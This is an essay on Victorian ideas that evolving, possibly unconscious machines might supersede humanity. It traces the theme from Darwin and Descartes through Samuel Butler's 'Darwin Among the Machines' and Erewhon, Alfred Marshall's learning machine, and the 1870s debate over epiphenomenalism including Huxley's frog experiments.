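# Victorian fears that unconscious machines would replace the human mind, and their later history

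## What the fear was, and the ideas that made it possible

In the twenty years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* (1859), several British writers considered the possibility that evolution might replace human beings with something that could do everything we do without feeling anything. The usual candidates were machines that would calculate, build, argue and perhaps compose. Here, "consciousness" means felt experience, such as the taste of tea, as opposed to the ability to tell tea from coffee. "Mind" is broader and covers thinking, perceiving and willing, whether or not any feeling comes with them. An "unconscious successor" is a kind of being that acts intelligently, has no felt experience, and takes humanity's place as the most powerful on Earth.

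Discussions of the subject often treat three different fears as one. The first is displacement, in which machines outdo us and take our place, as Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, suggested in a letter to a newspaper in 1863. The second is fading, in which our descendants stay in charge and still act intelligently, but more and more of what they do becomes automatic until they are no longer conscious. The third is decay, in which people still feel but grow weak and stupid because machines spare them all effort. George Eliot combined decay with displacement in an 1879 essay. Decay and fading can each occur without the other. Machines could feed and wash feeble, contented people who are still fully conscious, for example, and people who had lost consciousness could still act brilliantly.

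In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin (2018) date the first discussions of machines that reproduce and evolve to the 1860s, though they searched mainly English-language sources. By then readers knew of a theory of how species replace one another, a mechanical account of the living body, and factories in which machines made other machines.

### Natural selection

The American botanist Asa Gray explained Darwin's theory plainly to newcomers in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, a review for the *Atlantic Monthly* of July 1860. Far more creatures are born than can live, and perhaps one in a hundred or a thousand survives. They differ slightly from one another. Those with any advantage, however small, tend to survive, breed and fill the limited space, and the rest die out. Because offspring inherit their parents' traits, the useful ones become more common with each generation.

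In this account, a variant spreads because of its effect on survival and breeding, regardless of how life feels to the creature. If pain makes an animal pull away from a fire, selection can favour the capacity for pain. But if the nerves would have pulled the limb away anyway, and the pain merely accompanied the movement, the pain has no effect on survival for selection to act on.

Gray thought the future looked pleasant, and he hoped of selection "that it always works for good". He was alarmed by the past, because Darwin's theory seemed to trace everyone's ancestry to monkeys and a "simple primordial animal". Butler and Eliot worried about the future instead, reasoning that if humans had replaced something earlier, they might be replaced in turn.

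### Bodies as machines

The mechanical view of the body was more than two centuries old when Darwin wrote. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes asked readers who knew the moving figures that craftsmen built to regard the body as a far better arranged machine, made by God. He thought that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but that two tests would distinguish a machine in human form from a person. First, the machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched, but it could not arrange words to suit whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some tasks better than we do, as a clock measures time better, but it would fail at others because each of its actions needs its own arrangement of parts. Descartes held that reason, by contrast, is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion.

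Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough parts to cope with everything that happens in life. By moral certainty he meant certainty that only an unreasonable person would doubt, though it fell short of proof. His distinction between people and machines therefore rested partly on an estimate of what machines could be built, which better engineering could overturn.

Animals failed both tests, so Descartes concluded that they had no reason at all. Scholars dispute whether he also denied them feeling. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that he did. In Newman's reconstruction, mechanical causes are enough to explain everything an animal does except behaviour that looks reasoned, and they are the best explanation of that behaviour too. Since we should drop from our account of the world anything that explains nothing,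 we should drop the animal's soul, and all its consciousness with it. Other scholars hold that Descartes took animal behaviour to be automatic but still allowed animals sensation, and Newman himself thinks the argument falls short. An evolutionist could still adapt the argument as Newman reads it, and the Victorians asked whether a consciousness that did nothing would last.

Descartes held that animals were machines but exempted human beings because he believed they had rational souls. The French physician La Mettrie rejected this exemption in *Man a Machine* (1747), drawing on medical observations and a good deal of gossip. He wrote that an exhausted soldier sleeps through cannon fire and that opium changes what a man wants. He described a Swiss judge who was merciful when he fasted but capable of sending the innocent to the gallows after a large dinner. He also wrote that humans have the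 largest and most folded brains of any animal, followed by the beasts that most resemble us. La Mettrie concluded that states of the soul always correspond to states of the body, and called the body "a machine which winds its own springs".

These cases support the claim that mind depends on body, but not the idea that feeling is useless. La Mettrie thought his machines could feel, and his opium-taker is blissfully happy. An EBSCO reference article summarises his position as being that animals are machines that feel, and so are humans. A reader could accept mechanism in full and still have no reason to expect unfeeling machines to replace humans.

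Meanwhile, builders of automata were showing how far outward imitation could go. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the mechanical duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in Paris in 1738. Each wing had more than four hundred pieces, modelled on real anatomy, and the bird ate, drank and defecated. People were already crediting a machine with an inner process because of what came out of it. In 1751 the mathematician d'Alembert wrote that the duck digested its food as real animals do, but later investigators found that the tube from the mouth never reached the other end, and that someone had probably loaded the droppings before each show.

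Research on the nerves did more to support the mechanical view than any mechanical animal did. A reflex action is a bodily response that the nerves produce without any decision, such as a blink when something flies at the eye. Earlier physiologists had often given the soul a role even in involuntary movements. The seventeenth-century mechanist Giovanni Borelli, who explained the heart as a pump, still thought the soul had to start it. By the early nineteenth century Robert Whytt and Marshall Hall had sketched a simpler route. A stimulus sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord, and the signal passes back out to a muscle, which contracts. Hall presented the principle to the Royal Society in 1833 in *On the Reflex Function of the Medulla Oblongata and Medulla Spinalis*. Experiments on damaged animals also supported the mechanical view. In the 1820s Pierre Flourens showed that animals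 without a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, sat motionless until something stimulated them and then responded like automata. According to Prochazka and colleagues (2000), this result caused dismay because it shook the belief that the brain was the seat of the soul.

In an experiment published in 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the thigh of a decapitated frog, and the frog wiped it off with a foot. In the version given in later textbooks, the experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog then tries another foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby object. It seems to choose a new means to the same end, and most people took such choice as a mark of consciousness. Pflüger therefore credited the spinal cord with a psychic power of its own. His opponents concluded instead that purposive behaviour was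 possible without consciousness. Klein points out that if a headless frog can seem to act with purpose while no feeling guides it, as they claimed, the same may be true of an intact person. In his view, the experiments could not settle the dispute because each side could explain every new result.

British psychologists extended the idea of the reflex from the spinal cord to the brain. Anger's *The Victorian Automata/Automatism Schema* quotes Thomas Laycock's claim that reflexes of the brain run mechanically, without sensation, thought or volition intervening. W. B. Carpenter coined the phrase "unconscious cerebration" in 1852 for mental work that goes on outside awareness, and came to think that problem-solving and even composing symphonies could happen this way. He also observed that actions which at first take an effort of will become automatic habits, an observation behind the fear of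 fading. Carpenter still held that, at least in healthy people, the will directed the automaton, which worked out the details. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Huxley denied the will this role, arguing that consciousness accompanies what the body does but never affects it.

### Machines that calculate, and machines that make machines

All this made living things look more like machines, and over the same decades machines were taking on work that living things had done. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Darwin, soon after his voyage on the *Beagle*, went to one of Charles Babbage's London soirées and saw a demonstration of Babbage's work on the Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator. The engine works by repeated addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9,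 and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. Toothed wheels can repeat those two additions without any understanding of squares, for as long as someone turns the handle.

Descartes would have classed the Difference Engine with his clock, as another device that does one thing well. Babbage's later Analytical Engine, which he designed but never finished, was harder to class this way. It was designed to be controlled by punched cards, so that the same wheels could carry out quite different calculations.

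The classic passage on machines that build machines is in *Coningsby* (1844), a political novel by Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister. Its young hero tours the cotton mills of Manchester, which Disraeli had visited the year before. The narrator calls the machine a "supernatural slave", full of energy and free of all passion and emotion. He asks why anyone should say that it does not live, when its smoke is a kind of breath, it moves more regularly than a man, and the steam-engine roars like a workman singing. "And yet the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines," he adds, a sight that he says fills the mind with "awful" (awe-filled) speculation.

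Disraeli does not say what the speculation is. The chapter's mood is wonder, which soon turns to comedy when a mill-owner at the hotel tells the hero that Manchester is out of date and he ought to see Stalybridge. Nobody in it fears being replaced. Still, fifteen years before the *Origin*, Disraeli had brought together the ideas of tireless skill without emotion and machinery that makes machinery. He lacked any notion of descent. A lathe that cuts the parts of a loom is not reproducing, because it does not make another lathe that inherits its small peculiarities, and selection can act only on inherited differences.

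Asa Gray came closer in the same 1860 review, with a "homely illustration". People alter their machines as needed, he wrote, and fitting a new rudder to an old boat corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender", they would pass on such changes as cattle do. Gray described natural selection as the process that would follow. Old boats would wear out or sink, and people would choose the best sorts for each use and improve them further. The first boat would develop into the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the less useful forms in between went extinct. *Babbage Meets Darwin* suggests that this may be the first published comparison of biological evolution with the evolution of technology.

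Gray used boats to show that selection and creation could both be true, not to predict their future. He went on to the steamship, which sensible builders design afresh instead of bolting an engine to an old hull, and used it to represent God's special creation of a new species. The illustration is an odd one for *natural* selection, since people do all the choosing, as breeders do with pigeons. It also depended on supposing that boats could breed. Three years later Butler took that supposition seriously and asked what would follow if machines really did breed.

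### The argument in four premises

No Victorian writer laid the argument out formally. Put together from the ideas above, it has four premises:

1. *Mechanism.* A mechanism can do all the work of a mind.
2. *Idleness.* Consciousness adds nothing to that work.
3. *Selection.* Selection keeps whatever works best, meaning whatever best survives and multiplies.
4. *Reproduction.* Machines can come to vary and reproduce.

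If the mechanism premise is true, something could in principle match us at everything without being alive. If such things reproduce, they enter the competition that produced us, and selection lets the better performers crowd out the worse, possibly including us. So far, the winners might feel as much as we do. The idleness premise allows them to feel nothing, because if feeling is useless, a machine without it is at no disadvantage.

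However, these premises show only that such machines could feel nothing, not that they would. La Mettrie's machines had feelings. If consciousness is a by-product of a working brain, as Huxley believed, it might also be a by-product of a working machine. Nor does selection remove a trait merely because it is useless. The trait must also be a disadvantage, for example by using up food or causing hesitation that wastes time, so anyone who expects selection to eliminate consciousness has to show that consciousness is a disadvantage.

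The three fears depend on these premises to very different degrees. Displacement needs mechanism, selection and reproduction. It does not need idleness, because conscious machines could displace us just as thoroughly, though many people would mind that less. Reproduction can also be indirect. Gray's boats multiplied only in the sense that shipwrights kept copying the good ones, and machines that relied on human builders might still spread to our detriment.

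The fear of fading depends on the ideas of mechanism, idleness and selection, and on the assumption that consciousness puts an organism at some disadvantage. It doesn't require machines, because people already vary and reproduce. Of the three fears, it is the most exposed to evidence about consciousness itself. If feeling were shown to do something necessary, selection would be a reason to expect feeling to persist.

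The fear of decay required the fewest assumptions, and even someone who thought it absurd that a machine could ever think or breed could hold it. Machines only had to save people effort, as the steam engine already did, and heredity had to work in a way that made ease harmful. Selection could do this, since nothing keeps strength common once a weak man with an engine can raise as many children as a strong one. Many Victorians also believed in use-inheritance, the idea that the effects of neglecting an organ pass to one's offspring. Biologists have since abandoned it as a general account of heredity.

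## Samuel Butler and Alfred Marshall imagine evolving machines, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler was already an enthusiast for Darwin when he began writing about machines. He had gone to New Zealand after deciding he could not in conscience become a clergyman, and he read the *Origin* there with no training in natural history. In December 1862 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his dialogue about the book, which R. A. Streatfeild later collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). One speaker explains natural selection with local animals. The settlers' cats multiply by eating quail, run short of quail, and starve until only the strongest and smartest remain. The other speaker finds this "very horrid". A copy reached Darwin, who thought it explained his theory clearly and accurately and sent it to an English editor in the faint hope of a reprint. Six months after the dialogue appeared, Butler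 applied the theory to machinery.

### The letter of 1863

*Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler starts with the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machines, and ends with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. He says machines should count as a new kingdom of nature because they have developed far faster than plants and animals. He wants somebody to sort them into genera and species and to look for rudimentary organs, parts that have lost their use and survive only as a sign of descent. He also says that machines shrink as they advance, as some vertebrates have. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

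In Butler's mechanical kingdom, people do the selecting. He writes that "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. Asa Gray had made a similar point about boats, but Butler asks where the process ends. He argues that engineers keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that in time this power will be to machines what intellect has been to us. He concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that we will end as "the inferior race".

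If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, one would expect machines to become better and better servants. Butler hardly addresses this difficulty in the letter, beyond observing that every day more men spend their lives tending machines.

Butler describes the machines that will succeed us as our moral superiors. They will know no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience, and several of the troubles he says they will escape come from Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". He gives them minds in "perpetual calm" and the contentment of a spirit without wants, which makes them sound like Stoic sages. *Babbage Meets Darwin* takes him to mean that machines will be free of feeling and emotion, but this goes further than his words do, since contentment is a feeling.

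Butler predicts that people will live as horses and dogs do now, and live well, because machines will still need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. But he abruptly demands "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. Anyone who calls this impossible, he argues, proves that our servitude has already begun. He then offers the subject, free of charge, to the members of the Philosophical Society.

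### Machines as limbs

In July 1865 Butler, now back in London, published two articles that contradict each other. On 1 July *The Reasoner*, a London paper, printed "The Mechanical Creation", which he described in the 1901 preface to *Erewhon* as the 1863 letter rewritten and enlarged. On 29 July *The Press* printed "Lucubratio Ebria", a title that means roughly "drunken night-thoughts". In it Butler admits to a glass of hot whisky and water, and says that "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself, was wrong to treat machines as living things that would triumph over mankind.

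Butler now argues that machines are limbs. Other animals acquire their limbs through changes they neither intend nor control. But some ancestor of ours picked up a stick, got used to walking upright with it, and found that it also served as a club and a lever. People have added to their bodies on purpose ever since, and Butler calls man a "machinate" mammal. He describes an umbrella as an organ for wet weather and a train as a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can own at once. Bees, he says, have barely advanced because they have little that serves as hands and never learned to add new limbs.

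Butler used the idea to rank peoples by their tools, in the contemptuous terms of his day, but he thought the greatest bodily difference now lay between rich and poor. He argued that because a rich man could sail from New Zealand to England whenever he liked, science should class him as more highly organised than a poor man and measure him by his horsepower. By this standard, he considered the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world had seen.

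Natural selection still operates in this version, preserving tools because they help the people who have them, and what evolves is a person with tools. Butler could explain the same rapid progress and dependence on machinery without a rival race. The two articles differ over whether a machine can have interests apart from those of its users. A spade plainly has none, but it is much harder to say when a more complicated device would acquire some.

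### Could a machine be conscious?

Butler published his novel *Erewhon* anonymously at the end of March 1872. Its narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a people who have destroyed their machines and are horrified by his watch. He obtains the treatise that persuaded them to destroy them, and his translation, which leaves out whatever he finds too obscure, takes up three chapters.

The unnamed philosopher who wrote *The Book of the Machines* begins with the origin of consciousness. The earth was once a hot ball with a cooling crust, and an observer who knew no science would have been sure that nothing conscious could come of it. Since something did, he argues, we should not rule out new channels for consciousness, or even a new phase of mind as different from any we know as an animal's mind is from a vegetable's. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book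 of the machines'*, objects that this denies the uniformity of nature, on which science depends. That seems too harsh, because unchanging laws can produce new things when matter is arranged in new ways. A better objection is that the observer's mistake proves little about machines, since he would have been just as sure that granite would never think, and he would have been right.

The philosopher next looks for consciousness in plants. One plant closes its petals on a fly but ignores a raindrop or a bit of stick. "If this is unconsciousness, where is the use of consciousness?" he asks. His question restates the idleness premise. A writer who wanted unfeeling machines to succeed humans could have built on it, since an engine might also sustain itself without feeling anything. Butler's philosopher instead attributes consciousness to simpler organisms. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots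 along the floor and up the wall to the window, so he credits it with knowing what it wants. He suggests that we think potatoes and oysters have no emotions because they make no noise when we boil or open them. If light and heat move the potato by chemistry alone, he reasons, perhaps every human sensation is chemical and mechanical too.

Atmore reads the potato as a deliberate absurdity, meant to discredit the inference from purposeful behaviour to intention. As with Pflüger's headless frog, one can either credit the potato with a mind or conclude that purposeful behaviour does not require one.

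The philosopher tries to win either way:

- If plants and other simple mechanisms have some consciousness, then much of what we call mechanical action contains a little of it, and the more advanced machines already have its germs.
- If they have none, then evolution means that human beings descend from things without any consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from today's machines in the same way.

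If our ancestors did come from things that felt nothing, he says, only the apparent lack of a reproductive system counts against "conscious (and more than conscious) machines". This is a respectable argument that such machines are possible, but it gives no reason to think them likely. It also leaves out the possibility that consciousness depends on something found only in living tissue, in which case our ancestors could have acquired it while iron engines went on improving forever without it. A reader who expected unfeeling successors could also argue from the same premise that if unconscious things fed, grew and bred for ages before us, they might do so again after us.

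The last of the three chapters, *The Machines*, takes up the objection that an engine has no will. The philosopher replies that the driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but chooses to do so only where other people have told him to or when something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they give him food and warmth, and the engine also runs on food and warmth. The man is conscious of his wants and the engine seems not to be, but the philosopher calls this difference "temporary".

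Butler contributed the idea that machines would supersede us, but not the idea that feeling would be lost when they did. His machines may well become conscious, perhaps more so than we are. The philosopher hints otherwise only once, when he says that people are giving machines a self-acting power "better than any intellect". A being that could do without intellect might also do without consciousness, but he does not pursue this idea.

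### How machines breed, and who selects them

The speed of mechanical progress alarms the philosopher more than anything else, and he apologises for returning to it so often. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and compares this with what machines have achieved in the last thousand. If the twenty million years were a single day, that thousand would take up about four seconds. He says he fears no machine now in existence, but wants the more advanced ones destroyed while people still can. His comparison is too generous to machines, because their rapid progress comes from human ingenuity. Inventors can see a fault and redesign the part, whereas natural selection depends on useful variations arising by chance. The comparison therefore gives little idea of how fast machines would improve without inventors.

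Much of the middle chapter, *The Machines*, is about reproduction. The philosopher grants that nobody will ever see two steam-engines with their young playing at the door of the shed. But red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, an example Darwin had used in the *Origin*, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may likewise be part of the reproductive system of machines.

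An opponent might object that the machinery that makes a thimble is not a thimble, and that no thimble will make another. The philosopher replies that a butterfly does not lay butterflies either, and that most ants and bees do not breed. He argues that a steam-engine, though it looks like a single creature, is "a city or society" in which specialised machines breed each part and a further department assembles them.

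This partly fixes the weakness in Disraeli's vision of machines making machines, where nothing passed from parent to offspring. The clover comparison is still inexact. A bee carries the pollen that holds the clover's inheritance, but it does not choose how the seedling turns out. An engineer carries a machine's inheritance himself, in drawings and workshop habits, and alters it as he likes. Machines do have a line of descent, because people copy a good valve and abandon a bad one, but the designs pass from one machine to the next through human minds.

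The philosopher also answers an objection that the 1863 letter had not addressed. His opponents say that machines must always remain our inferiors, because they die out as soon as they stop serving us. He replies that the servant becomes the master by degrees too small to notice. Animals improve by struggling with one another, he argues, and machines, which cannot struggle, "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who neglects the best machinery falls behind competitors and may even die as a result.

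If one mill-owner buys a faster loom and another keeps the old one, the second loses trade and eventually the mill. Both only want to stay in business and do not care about advancing machinery, but the faster looms multiply and the owners who decline them drop out. Selection has acted on the users as well as on the looms. This is the best argument in the treatise, and it does not require the loom to be conscious or malicious.

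Dependence on machines explains why people might be unable to give them up, but it does not show that machines would rule. The philosopher estimates that without machines, or any knowledge of how to make them, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population without adding any food. But people depend on wheat in the same way. They would starve without it, and farmers spend their lives tending it, yet few people think it rules the earth. To rule people, machines would have to pursue ends of their own, and the philosopher obscures that step when he writes of "imperceptible approaches".

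The comforting forecast of 1863 reappears in *Erewhon* as the view of people the philosopher despises. They say that machines will look after us as we look after our dogs, that the change will come too gradually to hurt, and that we shall be better off. He has no real argument against them, but says he recoils from the thought of being superseded just as he does from the thought that his remotest ancestors were not human. If he believed that about his ancestors, he would lose all self-respect. Yet one half of his own dilemma about consciousness had traced the human race to things that could not feel. Butler gives him the disgust that many readers felt at Darwin and makes it the basis for a national policy.

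### The Erewhonian reply

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the treatise, and he uses the argument of *Lucubratio Ebria*. He argues that when a man digs with a spade, the spade lengthens his forearm and his hand becomes a joint. Machines, he says, are detachable limbs, and the human organism now advances mainly through them.

This defender's one worry is that machines make people more equal in strength and so soften competition, letting people of poor physique survive and pass it on to their children. In the end the whole body might become "purely rudimentary", like the useless little knob on the narrator's tobacco-pipe, which once kept the hot bowl off the table. The man would be nothing but soul and mechanism, "an intelligent but passionless principle of mechanical action". In the novel, the machines' defender voices this fear of a rudimentary body, but *Babbage Meets Darwin*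 presents it as Butler's own warning.

The first part of the worry is that weaker selection will cause decay. In the last part, Butler comes closest to imagining a successor without feeling, and this successor descends from us. But a being without passions can still be conscious. It might see, understand and remember without wanting anything very much, and the defender expressly says it would keep a soul.

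His reply works well for spades and umbrellas but less well for the looms. A limb serves its owner's will, but the philosopher had complained that owners were no longer free to put their machines down. The Erewhonians side with the philosopher and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after years of arguing about a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars then nearly ruin the country.

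### Was Butler joking?

Some reviewers took the chapters for an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler denied it in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurdity plausible. His target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. He told Darwin that he had not admitted this in the novel because it was already heretical enough and the joke was funnier without a commentary. In the preface to the second edition, later that year, Samuel Butler professed profound admiration for Darwin's theory. He hinted that his real target was a book guilty of "the specious misuse of analogy",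 but declined to name it.

Butler feared that he had offended Darwin, so he is not the best witness to his own intentions, but other evidence supports him on this point. The 1862 dialogue defends natural selection warmly, and in 1865 Butler told Darwin that the *Origin* had always delighted him. Atmore dates his break with Darwin to at least ten years after the first machine articles. Butler's story about the *Analogy* is harder to accept in full. By his own account the idea of the machines came first, so the *Analogy* cannot explain the letter of 1863. Atmore also thinks that Darwin's comparison of natural selection with the work of breeders was one of the targets, although he finds *Erewhon* less critical of Darwin than most readers suppose.

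It is unclear whether Butler believed any of this. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the philosopher's words as representative of Butler's thinking because they grew out of his earlier articles, but those articles took opposite sides. The view he stood by was the one about limbs, which he said in 1901 had led him to the theory of his *Life and Habit* (1877). Most likely he never expected machines to take over but did seriously wonder where a living body ends and its tools begin. The mill-owners' predicament is real whether or not he was joking.

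### Marshall's learning machine

Between Butler's articles and his novel, Alfred Marshall designed on paper a machine that could learn. Marshall was then a young Cambridge mathematician and later became one of the founders of modern economics. He described the machine in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to the Grote Club, a discussion society whose members included the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the logician John Venn. He had given the first paper in the series on 27 March 1867, and his notes of the club's discussions run from February to November of that year. "Ye Machine" was not published until 1994, so very few Victorians can have known of it.

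Marshall wanted to find out how much of the mind could be explained mechanically. W. S. Jevons, another economist, was trying in these years to build a mechanical model of the mind from George Boole's logic and Babbage's engines. Cook (2005), in *Minds, machines and economic agents*, finds that readers at Cambridge interpreted Boole and Babbage more cautiously than Jevons did. Marshall proposed that mechanical causes account for everything animals do and, together with self-consciousness, for the human mind.

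Marshall's machine has a great many wheels between its sensors and its moving parts. Whenever two wheels make part of a turn at the same time, the machine joins them with a light, loose band. After that, turning one wheel tends to turn the other, though the band slips if anything resists. The band gets tighter each time the two wheels turn together again.

For example, the light-wheel turns when the machine detects a flame, and the heat-wheel turns when something burns the machine's hand. The heat-wheel also moves the arm, so a burn makes the machine pull back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving the heat-wheel takes a pull of 3 units, that a new band pulls with 1 unit, and that the band's pull grows by 1 unit each further time the two wheels turn together.

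1. The machine touches a flame. Both wheels turn together and a band joins them, with a pull of 1. When the machine next sees a flame at a distance, the light-wheel turns, the band slips, and the arm stays put.
2. A second burn raises the pull to 2, and the band still slips.
3. A third burn raises it to 3. Now the sight of a flame turns the light-wheel, the band drags the heat-wheel round with it, and the machine draws back its arm before any heat arrives.

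The machine has learned to associate flames with burns without anyone building that response into it. Because it rearranges its own bands, it avoids, at least in principle, Descartes's objection that every action needs its own arrangement of parts. The rule's weakness is that it links whatever happens together. If a bell rang at every burn, the machine would learn to flinch at bells. Marshall also described how it could learn from the good or bad results of its actions.

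Marshall called this set of wheels the Cerebellum and added a second level, the Cerebrum, to provide foresight. This let the machine work through a sequence of future events internally before it moved. For instance, it might foresee that a flame would burn it and that the burn would cause damage, and choose another way round the hearth. Marshall then considered how such a machine could acquire language, arithmetic, geometry and the natural sciences.

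The theologian William Paley had imagined a watch that made other watches, and Marshall supposed that his machine "might make others like itself". The copies would inherit its instincts, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation". Butler's machines relied on engineers to pass on their traits and on customers to select among them, but Marshall's needed neither. Marshall thought selection might even give machines sympathy and a moral character, whereas Butler's philosopher warned against ever trusting a machine's moral sense. Marshall also thought that a very powerful machine, able to hold more associations in view at once than we can, might discover laws of nature unknown to us. It might then dig its own coal where nobody had thought to look, without the colliers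 and stokers on whom Butler's engines depended.

Marshall offered all this as a way to study the mind and did not suggest that anyone should build the machine. He excluded only self-consciousness from the mechanism. In this he followed the Scottish philosopher James Ferrier, who held that an intelligence, whatever it knows, must also have some awareness of itself. Self-consciousness in that sense is narrower than felt experience, since a dog may feel pain without thinking of itself as the one in pain. Yet Marshall held that mechanism explained everything a dog does. If so, the dog's pain is not needed to explain why it runs from the fire, and we cannot tell from the machine's wheels and bands whether it feels anything when its heat-wheel turns.

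## The dispute over whether consciousness does anything, 1870 to 1879

If pain plays no part in making a dog run from a fire, as Marshall held, it may play no part when a person runs. The English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson accepted this in 1870, arguing that pain does not make us avoid things and pleasure does not make us pursue them. He admitted that the idea was hard to hold on to, because we talk about our actions as if the opposite were true.

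Hodgson's example was a man who finds the June sun painfully hot and pulls down a green blind. In an earlier book he had argued that the pain must have some effect, since otherwise nothing would explain why the man reached for the blind instead of doing something else. He now thought this was a mistake. In his new view, the heat sets off a movement in the nerves, which both produces the pain and moves the arm. If the same movement occurred without the pain, the man would still pull down the blind. We credit the pain because we can feel it but cannot observe our own nerves.

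The American psychologist William James, who became the best-known opponent of the conscious-automaton theory, thought Hodgson had taken the decisive step. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James wrote that Hodgson compared feelings to the colours on a mosaic, which play no part in how the stones hold one another in place. Hodgson also accepted that feelings cannot cause one another. On his view, when good news seems to make us glad, the nerve process behind hearing the news has set off the nerve process behind the gladness. The theory, which philosophers now call epiphenomenalism, turns the idleness premise into a complete account of the mind: the brain produces consciousness, and consciousness never affects what the body does.

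Douglas Spalding, who reviewed books for *Nature* and the *Examiner*, reached the same view without any special knowledge of physiology. In November 1874 he wrote to *The Spectator*, a London weekly, quoting his own articles to show that he had reached it before Thomas Huxley. In one of them, a Mr Brown wonders how much to give to a memorial fund for John Stuart Mill. Greed, vanity, respect for Mill and the fear of seeming shabby come and go before he writes a cheque for £5. Because he notices his thoughts but not his nerves, he supposes that his thoughts moved his fingers.

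Spalding objected that Mr Brown's view breaks the law of the conservation of energy. By then physicists held that energy changes form but never appears or disappears. The energy that moves a finger comes from the muscles and nerves. If a feeling gave an extra push, energy would appear from nowhere, and if nervous energy turned into a feeling, some would disappear. Spalding expected that anyone who could measure all the forces in an animal's body would find that they fully explained its movements, without any contribution from feelings. The Spectator replied that nobody had measured the energy in a brain, and called the physicists' confidence a "superstition". That was a fair complaint in 1874, although The Spectator gave no positive reason to think that the brain was an exception.

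### Huxley's frogs and Mesnet's sergeant

Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, brought the theory to a wide public in August 1874, when he lectured at Belfast to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He published a revised text that November as *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874). He began his argument with a man whose spinal cord is completely severed in the middle of the back. The man feels nothing when someone pinches or burns his feet, and he cannot move his legs at will. But if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as before the injury. Huxley inferred that the part of the cord below the break produces this movement without consciousness, and that a frog's cord is unlikely to be conscious if a man's is not.

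He then described three operations on frogs, each of which leaves the animal with more of its nervous system than the one before:

- *Cutting across the spinal cord.* The frog can no longer move its hind legs at will. Like Pflüger's headless frog, it still wipes acid off its skin below the cut, and it uses the other foot if the experimenter holds the first.
- *Taking out the front two-thirds of the brain.* The frog sits upright and never stirs unless something touches it. Thrown into water, it swims as well as an intact frog, and an irritant makes it walk or jump.
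- *Taking out only the foremost part of the brain.* The frog may live for months or years. It swallows food that someone puts in its mouth but will starve sooner than feed itself. If it is sitting on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs over the edge one leg at a time and settles on the back of the hand. It seems blind, yet when something irritates it from behind, it jumps round a book standing between it and the light.

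The German physiologist Goltz had published the last set of experiments, and Huxley had repeated them with the same results. Huxley thought that if a frog's machinery could do this much without consciousness, it might well do everything a frog does without it.

As a human parallel he used a case that the French physician Mesnet had published that July. F., a 27-year-old sergeant, was shot in the skull at the battle of Bazeilles, in the Franco-Prussian War. He bayoneted the soldier who had shot him, walked about two hundred yards and collapsed. He could not use the right side of his body for a year. A few months after the wound he began to have strange spells, which came every 15 to 30 days and lasted 15 to 30 hours. Between spells he was an intelligent and kindly hospital attendant.

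During a spell F. walked about, ate, smoked and went to bed at his usual hours. But he gave no sign of pain when pricked with pins, ignored noises, and drank vinegar as readily as water. Only his sense of touch seemed to work as well as normal, or better. Once, in the garden, someone handed him the walking stick he had dropped. He felt its bent handle several times, seemed to listen, and shouted to a comrade that there were at least twenty of them. Then he lay down behind a tree and aimed an imaginary rifle. Mesnet later got him to repeat the scene by putting him in the same position.

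F. had once sung in a café. In one of his spells he began to hum, dressed carefully and searched his bed as if for sheet music. Mesnet rolled up part of a magazine novel and gave it to him. When sunlight from a window fell on F. like footlights, he stopped, unrolled the paper and sang three songs perfectly.

On another occasion F. sat down to write to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet had laid ten sheets of paper in a pile, and he kept pulling away the top one as F. wrote. The fifth sheet had only a signature on it. F. then read the blank page over, moving his lips, and made corrections exactly where the faulty words would have been.

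Huxley asked whether F. had dreamed that he was skirmishing or had been a senseless mechanism, like one of Vaucanson's automata. He thought the evidence from the frogs made the second answer reasonable, though he granted that nobody could prove it. He compared a learned song to the tune in a wound-up musical box, which plays when a finger touches the stop.

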